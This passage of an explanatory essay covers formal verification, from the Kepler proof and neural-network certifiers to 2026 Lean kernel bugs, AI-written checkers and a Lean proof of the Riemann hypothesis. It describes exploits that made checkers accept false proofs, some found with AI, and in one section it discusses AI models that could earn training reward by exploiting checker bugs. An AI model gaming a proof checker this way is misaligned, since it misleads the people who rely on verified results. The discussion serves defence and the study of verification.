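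Most of the other mistakes were minor. Hales and colleagues' list of corrections changes 0.2274 to 0.02274 and restores the definitions of two constants that were missing from the published text. The team corrected hundreds of small errors in all. Bauer and Nipkow's work also exposed a bug in the Java program, in code that used symmetry to skip cases. The original calculation never ran that code, but the bug made the program miss two graphs in an early draft of the new proof.

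None of these mistakes made the theorem false, so the referees' confidence in it was justified. But their review missed a gap in the hardest part of the written argument, which the *Annals* policy leaves to traditional refereeing. The formal proof does not show that the original is now free of errors, because the team formalised the redesigned proof.

### What readers still have to trust

In 2014 Hales told *New Scientist* that the technology "cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process". *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, discusses this remark. The 2017 paper is more cautious, because people still have to check the definitions, the axioms and how the parts fit together.

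The definitions are short. Under the formal theorem, every packing has a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so πr³/√18 balls would fill π/√18 of it. The term cr² allows for balls near the edge and becomes negligible relative to the first term as r grows. Hales kept volume out of the statement so that readers would not need to check a formal definition of it. The team also proved that square roots, distances, π and the other concepts in the statement have their usual properties.

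A flaw in HOL Light could also undermine the result. Adams points out in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that HOL Light's proof scripts are ordinary computer programs, which can interfere with the system that checks them. One five-line script briefly changes the stored name of "true" to "false" and leaves HOL Light with a proof of a false statement. Adams also inserted a false theorem into a sample of Flyspeck code and challenged readers to work out how HOL Light came to accept it.

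Nobody is likely to do this by accident, but Hales had paid about ten contributors a bounty for each lemma they proved. Adams argues that an auditor should therefore assume someone might cheat. He exported the main part of the proof as 1.3 billion elementary steps and replayed them in HOL Zero, a simpler system designed to block such tricks. The replay succeeded and added no axioms, but it left out all three computations. Adams does not count it as an independent audit because he had worked on Flyspeck.

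No single HOL Light session proved the whole conjecture. The main theorem proved in HOL Light is that the conjecture holds if the nonlinear inequalities are true and the list of tame graphs is complete. The team proved the inequalities in about 600 separate sessions, then combined the results in a modified version of HOL Light. This version accepts a theorem from another session only if a digital fingerprint shows that its statement, and all the definitions and axioms behind it, are the same in both. Combining the results also confirmed that none of the 23,000 inequalities was missing.

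The list of graphs came from a theorem proved in Isabelle. Someone translated the theorem's statement into HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light proof uses it as an assumption. Hales calls this "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". If the translated definition of "tame" were slightly broader than the original, the HOL Light proof would depend on a claim that had never been proved in Isabelle.

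Hales and colleagues give good reasons to think the theorem is safe to transfer. The two systems use closely related logics, and the statement concerns graphs with at most 15 nodes, so in principle one could write it as a single formula for a SAT solver. But these reasons only show that a correct translation would be true in HOL Light. Checking that the translation is correct still means comparing two sets of definitions. Anyone who proves bounds on a network with one tool and uses them in another faces the same problem.

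Proving the list complete inside HOL Light would remove the need for a translation. Unlike Isabelle, HOL Light does not accept the result of compiled code as a proof, so the calculation would be much slower. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced a new, partly automatic translation of the Isabelle definitions, and Solovyev's experiments suggested that HOL Light could finish the calculation in about 3,000 hours. By 2022 nobody had checked whether the new translation agreed with the old one.

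## TorchLean and verified certifiers: networks defined inside a proof assistant

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture relies on one translation between proof assistants that was done by hand. A trained network usually goes through several translations before a verifier analyses it, and a mistake in any of them can mean that a correct proof is about the wrong network. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of these translations by defining the network in the proof assistant Lean and using the same definition to train it, run it and prove things about it.

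### How the property can change on the way to the verifier

Many researchers build their networks in PyTorch. An export program then writes the network to a file, often in a format called ONNX, and the verifier reads that file. The network or the property can change at several points without causing an error message:

- Some exporters record only the operations that one sample input triggers. Suppose a program brightens dark images before classifying them. If the sample is a bright image, the exported network has no brightening step, so a robustness proof for a dark image is about a different function.
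- Software may rewrite a network to make it faster, for example by merging the steps of attention into one operation. In many language models, a mask stops each word from drawing on later words. If the merged operation leaves out the mask, the verifier analyses a network that can look ahead.
- A file may store a colour photograph pixel by pixel or one colour at a time. Both layouts contain the same number of values, so the network accepts either, but the wrong one scrambles the picture.
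- Many programs rescale images before classifying them. If they divide pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 0.1 after rescaling is only 0.025 in the original image. Someone who overlooks this will think the guarantee is four times as strong as it is.
- Number formats have limits. Softmax computes e^s for each score s, and for scores of 100 and 99 its exact outputs are about 0.73 and 0.27. But e^100 is too large for a 32-bit float, so a naive program divides infinity by infinity and gets no valid answer. Subtracting 100 from both scores first avoids the problem. In exact arithmetic the two programs are the same function, so a proof about the ideal network cannot tell them apart.

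Surveys of deep-learning bugs, which George and colleagues cite, include many ordinary mistakes of this kind, such as wrong tensor shapes and mismatched preprocessing.

### One graph, several kinds of arithmetic

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. PyTorch usually detects incompatible tensor shapes only when the program runs, and it sometimes stretches the smaller tensor to fit. In TorchLean, the shape is part of the tensor's type, which Lean checks before the program runs. Lean therefore rejects a program that passes 784 values to a layer that takes 3,072, and the programmer has to request any stretching explicitly. But the types record only sizes, so this check would miss a mistake such as swapping the rows and columns of a 28 × 28 image, which leaves its type unchanged.

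TorchLean then turns the program into a graph, which is a list of operations that each take their inputs from earlier entries. The same graph can work with different kinds of numbers. Consider a graph that adds 1 to its input, subtracts 2^24 and applies a ReLU. For an input of 2^24, the results are

- 1 with exact real numbers;
- 0 with 32-bit floats, because rounding loses the 1;
- [0, 2] with intervals that have 32-bit ends and outward rounding.

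A theorem about the graph has to state which arithmetic the graph uses. TorchLean has two models of 32-bit floats. One reproduces the format bit by bit, including infinities and invalid results, and Lean can run it. The other calculates each operation exactly and then rounds the result, which is easier to use in proofs. George and colleagues proved that the two models agree on basic arithmetic as long as every result is finite.

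To prove bounds, TorchLean applies interval arithmetic to each operation in turn. The team proved that, for a limited set of operations, correct input bounds always give correct output bounds. Each entry in the graph depends only on earlier ones, so the bounds remain correct through to the output for a network of any size.

Interval bounds are often too loose, so TorchLean can also enclose each ReLU between straight lines, as α,β-CROWN does. An outside verifier can do the heavy optimisation needed to choose good lines. Its certificate lists the interval and lines for every entry in the graph, along with any ReLUs it treated as always active or always inactive. Lean recalculates each entry's bounds from the earlier ones and rejects the certificate if they don't match. If the certificate treats a ReLU as inactive, for example, Lean checks that the upper bound on its input is at most 0. Marabou's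 developers left this layer-by-layer check to future work. Huan Zhang of the α,β-CROWN team co-wrote the TorchLean paper.

### What TorchLean proves and what it assumes

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph | Defined in Lean |
| Translation from program to graph | Proved for simple forward programs only |
| Interval bounds | Proved for supported operations |
| Straight-line bounds | Proved for some operations |
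| Gradients used in training | Proved in exact arithmetic, except at points such as the corner of a ReLU |
| Agreement between the two float models | Proved for basic arithmetic with finite results |
| Agreement between the float models and the processor | Assumed |
| GPU code | Tested or assumed |

George and colleagues distinguish "proved", meaning there is a Lean theorem, from "checked", meaning a program written in Lean accepted some data. Their benchmark results are only checked. For speed, the checker used Lean's ordinary 64-bit floats, which the processor handles directly and Lean's kernel cannot reason about. Rounding can make bounds computed with floats wrong. In one of the team's stress tests, an interval computed with ordinary 32-bit floats collapsed and excluded the true sum, which outward rounding would have kept inside. The Imandra checker for Marabou's certificates gives stronger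 evidence because it uses exact numbers and has a soundness proof.

TorchLean includes a theorem that FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention in blocks, gives the same result as ordinary attention. In the simplified code shown in the paper, the FlashAttention operator is defined as ordinary attention, so the theorem is true by definition. It can justify swapping one operator for the other in a graph, but it provides no evidence that the FlashAttention GPU program is correct. The team acknowledges this and tests the GPU program against ordinary attention instead.

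The arithmetic model also matches the processor only under certain conditions. Some hardware replaces very small results with zero, or rounds once after a multiplication and addition instead of twice. The floating-point standard does not fix the results of functions such as e^x, so two machines that follow it can disagree. A theorem about a deployed network must therefore assume that the machine's operations match the model. TorchLean names this assumption so that readers can see which theorems depend on it.

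### Small experiments and long running times

George and colleagues tried 30 problems about classifiers of handwritten digits, in the format of the verification competition. Interval bounds in Lean proved none of them, in 6 seconds. Straight-line bounds proved 6 in 23 seconds. With better slopes imported from an outside optimiser, they still proved 6, but in 14 seconds. An outside verifier, α-CROWN, reported 13 in about 8 seconds, but George and colleagues do not count such results as trusted until Lean has replayed their certificates. They suggest that proving more in Lean will require certificates with tighter intermediate bounds or case splits.

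In another experiment, Lean certified 318 of 360 digit images against changes of up to 0.02 per input value, taking 0.03 milliseconds per image. This classifier has 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layers, so it has no ReLUs, the main difficulty in neural network verification. Without them, a short formula gives exactly how far any label's lead can fall.

The slowest part is running a network in the bit-level float model. One step in designing a neural controller, with networks of width 100, took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. The team also trained transformers, image generators and other modern networks. These runs show that the software can handle such networks, but they do not prove properties of the trained networks.

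### A certifier verified in Dafny

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, verified the certifier instead of building the network in a proof assistant. They wrote it in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what their code should do and an automatic prover checks that it does. The certifier uses the Lipschitz check described earlier, certifying an image if the predicted label's score exceeds every other label's score by more than L·ε. One proof covers the program for every network it accepts, so certifying a new image takes only a few multiplications and comparisons, about 8 milliseconds in practice.

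The team based the design on an unverified certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues, and found three ways to fool the original:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10^−9 to the length of a vector before dividing by it. For very short vectors this made L too small. The team repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the ideal network's answers unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. The team found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
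- The code certified any output in which all the scores were equal, at every radius. A tie is exactly where a tiny change is most likely to alter the label.
- With extremely small weights, rounding made L equal to 0, so the code certified everything.

The method itself was also unsound. L depends on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and Leino's team estimated this with the power method. That method approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small, even if the code has no bugs.

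Tobler and colleagues switched to Gram iteration, which approaches the answer from above. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular direction by 4, the answer is the larger factor, 4. A simple upper bound is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose squares both factors, giving 9 and 16. The same bound is then √(9² + 16²) ≈ 18.4, and its square root, which undoes the squaring, is 4.28. Another round gives 4.05. No estimate falls below the true value, so stopping early only makes the certifier more conservative.

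The verified certifier accepted nearly as many images as the original. The difference was 0.02 percentage points for a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons and at most 0.30 points across the three classifiers. Calculating L with exact fractions took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a colour-photograph classifier with 1,536 hidden neurons.

The team assumed some standard facts about matrices without proving them, so Dafny does not check everything behind the theorem. The certifier also handles only ReLU networks without biases. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the scores come from the ideal network, which is why Murray could later find false certificates for this certifier.

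Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the Rocq proofs for the 2026 certifier that accounts for rounding, and personally audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements.

### Networks in Isabelle and Rocq

Researchers had put networks inside a proof assistant before TorchLean. In 2023 Achim Brucker and Amy Stell published tools for importing trained networks into Isabelle/HOL and proving safety or correctness properties there. Importing a network requires translating it, and in 2025 Leo Gummersbach and colleagues addressed that step with a formally verified converter for Rocq.

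Exporting a network from Isabelle raises the rounding problem again. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022) notes that code generated from Isabelle definitions should keep the properties proved there, apart from details such as the change from real numbers to floats.

Isabelle can also be used to prove theorems about networks in general. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) formally proves that networks with one hidden layer can approximate continuous functions as closely as desired. Such a theorem shows that a suitable network exists but cannot certify a particular trained network.

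### Where the gap goes

A shared definition removes the need to translate between training, running and proving only if all three happen in Lean, and most networks come from elsewhere. In TorchLean's benchmark, a Python script converted the ONNX networks and their properties into a form that Lean could read. If the script had mixed up a tensor layout, Lean would have checked bounds for the wrong network. George and colleagues fairly call the script an explicit boundary that people can audit, but it is the kind of conversion they set out to avoid.

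Few people would deploy a network that runs 80,000 times slower in Lean, so there is another gap between the network defined in Lean and the one deployed. The team suggests running a small interpreter for the graph on the device, or generating C or Rust code and proving that it matches the graph. Either way, users still have to trust a compiler and a processor, as they do with Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. GPU libraries are harder to trust because they may run different code on different hardware.

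The network's definition is part of the trusted base too. A reader can check the short definitions behind Gonthier's theorem, but nobody can check millions of weights by reading them. Comparing hashes could confirm that the proof and the deployed program use the same weight file, but not that they interpret it the same way. Comparing their outputs on test images would catch most layout errors, since a scrambled image usually gets the wrong label, but it would miss a radius stated in the wrong units, which doesn't affect the network's outputs. Including preprocessing in the verified graph is safer because the theorem is then about the original image.

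TorchLean therefore moves much of the gap to the import script, the compiler and the chip, and makes it easier to see. This is useful because engineers can test a named assumption or choose software that satisfies it. Murray ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor and tested that the results followed the rounding rules in the theorem. This is practical for a small classifier, but large networks depend on merged operations and hardware-specific GPU code, which Murray leaves to future work.

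## Lean in 2026: kernel bugs, verified checkers and the Riemann hypothesis

The theorems in TorchLean are only as reliable as Lean's kernel, which accepts or rejects each proof. In July 2026 the kernel accepted an invalid proof about a famous conjecture, and so did a separately written checker. Four months later, mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

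### An invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from an AI system, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

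*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes a bug in how the kernel handled data types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one. If the stored data didn't use a parameter, the conversion dropped that parameter before the kernel had checked it, so a malformed expression there could go undetected. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but a Lean file can contain programs that send definitions straight to the kernel.

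Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda checked the expression that the kernel skipped, but this copy was a week old and had an unrelated bug, a missing check on expressions that extract one component of a larger object. The proof used such an expression in the part that the kernel skipped. A current copy would have rejected the proof, because Bailey's project had already fixed the bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

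On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", the statement that is never true. Anything follows from "false", so the same trick could have proved any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Some users suggested restricting the programs that a Lean file may contain. De Moura rejects this idea because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He argues that the kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions by itself.

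This was the kernel's second such bug in a week. Patrick Hulin had found the other with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, release notes in the Lean Language Reference. Exploiting Hulin's bug required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect users who followed the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges that the Collatz bug could be exploited even when users followed that procedure.

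Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. They found more programming mistakes and fixed them all.

### Whether a second checker helps

Lean stores every proof as a large data object so that other programs can check it. Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, is sceptical of this practice in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic. He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

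Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. In Isabelle and HOL Light, developers construct complicated data types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. A mistake there can make the construction fail but cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles such types itself, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Lean's developers have since begun simplifying their kernel.

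Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further kernel bugs from the AI-assisted search. This is good evidence that nanoda and Lean's kernel mostly have different bugs. It isn't quite the kind of example Paulson asked for, because the searchers were looking for kernel bugs and nobody was offering the resulting proofs as real mathematics. But false proofs that pass a kernel are so rare that the lack of earlier catches was only weak evidence against second checkers.

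How much a second checker helps depends on where the errors come from. If two checkers each missed one honest mistake in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would miss the same mistake only one time in a million. These made-up odds don't apply to an attacker, who can build a single proof that triggers a bug in each checker, as Kumar's proof did. With a second checker, an attacker needs two bugs instead of one, but this helps only if users keep both programs up to date.

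Separately written programs can also share a mistake. Lean4lean, another checker, had the Collatz bug because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs 36 checkers, written in languages ranging from C++ to COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs. In late November, nine of the checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. Six of those nine, written in five languages, accepted the same one. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, but that is partly because developers use these tests to find and fix bugs in their checkers.

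### When the author might be looking for a bug

The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit the system. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

This precaution is sensible because, if training rewards an AI model whenever the checker accepts its proof, exploiting a bug earns the same reward as proving the theorem. A person who mistakenly believes a false theorem is very unlikely to trigger a kernel bug, since nobody doing ordinary mathematics writes the kind of malformed definition required. An AI system can try huge numbers of unusual constructions and keep whatever the checker accepts. A checker's long record with honest proofs is therefore poor evidence that it will withstand proofs found this way. Similarly, a neural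 network verifier's record on ordinary networks is poor evidence that it will withstand networks built to fool it.

So far, the danger seems mostly potential. In a forum post, Jason Rute (2025) warned that AI might exploit anything from misleading declarations to a true soundness bug, but added that this had been rare. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. The events of July show only that AI can find such bugs when people direct it to.

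### Con-leche and con-ron

Breitner thought the real remedy was a verified checker. He began on 30 July with a different kind of checker, which would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This would have provided separate evidence for each proof, much like a certificate. The checker could handle a large part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

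The replacement, con-leche, comes with one theorem that covers every proof it will check. Gonthier took the same approach with his reducibility checker. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. On 15 October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche was part of Lean.

The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The model interprets each type as a set and each expression as a member of its type's set. It interprets "false" as the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of "false".

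This addresses two worries that Mario Carneiro (2023), the developer of lean4lean, distinguished in a forum discussion. The kernel might accept something that Lean's rules forbid, or the rules themselves might be inconsistent. Carneiro worried more about the kernel, since a large program can easily contain trivial errors, and the bugs of 2026 were indeed programming errors.

Con-leche's theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. The model uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), by Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino, shows that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when ZFC with those cardinals can. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in this form, so a valid Lean proof of it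 would show that it also follows from those axioms.

Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a bug in the kernel could have let a faulty proof through. But users now have to trust the kernel only on this one fixed proof, which they can recheck with other programs, instead of on every new proof, including any designed to exploit the kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena includes con-leche's code base among its tests, and nanoda accepts it. Because Claude wrote the proof, these outside checks matter more than they would for a proof by a person. No check can remove the assumption about set theory, because a consistent system this strong cannot prove its own consistency.

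The theorem covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler that turns it into a running program, or the runtime library that the program uses. Marc Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a runtime bug in which a function for extracting part of a string misbehaved when given an extremely large position. Ilunga's team exploited the bug to make Lean 4.33.1 display its usual check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof, although the kernel's rules were not at fault.

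To guard against such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust as con-ron, which is proved to follow con-leche's algorithm. A false theorem that passed both checkers would probably have to exploit similar bugs in the Lean and Rust compilers or runtimes, which de Moura considers very unlikely. Running both would not help if con-leche's correctness proof were wrong, so nanoda, which has a different design, is still a useful check.

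Verification made the Imandra checker for Marabou slow, but con-leche is verified and still fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

### Four questions about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

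Nobody had read the 17 million lines overnight, so the communities relied on four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's 12 November post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Buzzard first considers whether a Lean statement matches the intended theorem. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, although nobody can prove it. Longer statements are harder to check. A statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

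The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is one line long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. It also excludes the point 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but must have a value in Lean.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 results with code, the Lean files do not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI never claimed that every file covered the main result, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem whenever a paper came with code would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

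Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check for a large project. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof has 175,187 modules, which are separate files that Lean compiles in turn. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all of them without errors and recorded the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got an identical file when they exported the proof.

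The code must also prove the statement that people have vetted, which can be hard to confirm because a Lean file can change the meaning of ordinary symbols. Rute's *A better Lean checker* (2025) gives an example that redefines "+" as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid, since 1 × 0 = 0, but Lean's standard tools at the time displayed the theorem without indicating that "+" had been redefined.

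The remedy is to write the statement in a separate, trusted file. For the Riemann hypothesis, this file imported only Mathlib and left the proof blank. A tool called comparator then checks that the untrusted project proves the same theorem, stated with the same definitions. The user also lists the permitted axioms, as the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package site, explains. The proof needed only Lean's three standard axioms. Con-leche's separately written comparison mode confirmed the match too. Sutherland also checked that the project's compiled copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

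What remains is whether the proof itself is valid. This table gives Sutherland's results by the evening of 20 November.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| Nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, newest version, on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes on 64 threads |
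| Con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | Declined to give a verdict |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |

The supplied versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Like an "unknown" result from a network verifier, this was not evidence against the theorem. By the next day, the communities had reported that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the exported proof.

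Checking an export matters because a Lean project can run code while it compiles. Adams had shown that HOL Light's proof scripts could interfere with the system checking them, and someone could try the same with malicious Lean code. The export is 62 gigabytes of plain data, so it cannot run anything. Checking it also protects against the string bug that Ilunga described. Alpöge's project used Lean 4.33.1, which still had that bug, so Lean's check marks alone would not have been enough. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, and Sutherland's instructions are to build con-leche with a later version of Lean, in which the bug is fixed.

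The checks were not entirely independent, because Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker or Sutherland the only person to run one. But Bailey's nanoda, the official kernel and the many repeated runs make it very hard to see how a false proof could have passed.

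A 76,000-line version of the proof appeared on 25 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed both versions. The new version is less than a two-hundredth of the original length and close in size to Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem. It makes the result little more certain, but people can realistically study it.

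Even longer proofs may be too large for the current procedure. De Moura mentions one Lean project of over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. He expects independent checkers to need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed.

### Correct proofs that nobody yet understands

The certification established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but few people, if any, could yet explain why. Stewart had made a similar complaint about the four-colour theorem, and the argument resumed well before November. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

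Thomas Hales, whose own proof had exhausted its referees, gave a different answer in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. Hales judges mathematics by whether it is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. By that standard, a formal proof is valuable even before anyone understands it. He also describes how much faster such proofs have become to produce. His team spent years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, while Anthropic's system produced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

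In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues for the value of understanding a proof. Friedman draws on an account of proof as a dialogue in which a prover tries to convince a sceptic. Lean can act as the sceptic, and Friedman believes the theorems it verifies, but people who do the doubting themselves can also learn why a theorem is true. For example, someone who tries and fails to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will come to see why two is the limit. A certificate doesn't give its reader this insight, so Friedman regards relying on one as basically an appeal to authority.

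The word "authority" is a little unfair to Lean, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, as dozens of people did for the Riemann hypothesis. Still, most readers will only see the announcement, and for them the word is accurate. A more reliable checker would not answer Friedman's main point, because even a perfect one would show only that a theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities seem to accept this, since they look forward in their statement to work that explains the new ideas in Alpöge's proof.

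Friedman also objects that OpenAI treated its October problems as solved on the day it released the papers, before other mathematicians could verify the solutions. Someone who cares only about reliability has reason to agree with this objection. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard saw no reason to expect the Lean proofs to fail his tests, but for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the tests.

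## ACAS Xu: proved properties and an unsafe controller

Engineers who verify a neural network usually have to write the statement they will prove, whereas a mathematician checking a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis already has the statement. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why the choice of statement matters. Researchers proved many properties of a prototype's networks, but others later found that the same prototype could steer an aircraft into a near-collision.

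### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu gives turning advice to help the aircraft that carries it, called the ownship, avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes training networks to approximate such a table, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. The prototype that Katz and colleagues verified has 45 networks and takes up less than 3 megabytes.

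Each network receives five numbers:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet;
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured anticlockwise from the ownship's heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading, measured the same way;
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second.

ACAS Xu scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. It issues the one with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

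### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 says that if the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the ownship, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". With angles in radians and s for a score, the formal version is: if

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then s(clear of conflict) is not the lowest score. Property 5 requires a "strong right" advisory whenever a nearby intruder is coming from the left. Formally, if

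250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400,

then s(strong right) is the lowest score.

The table gives the results for all ten. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network.

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 |
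| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | – |
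| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | Proved | 5.5 |

Calling these properties "proved" needs a small qualification, because the verifier used floating-point arithmetic. It reset its calculation whenever the accumulated error passed 10^−6, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

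The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the property was wrong and the networks were fine. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away, which the developers considered acceptable.

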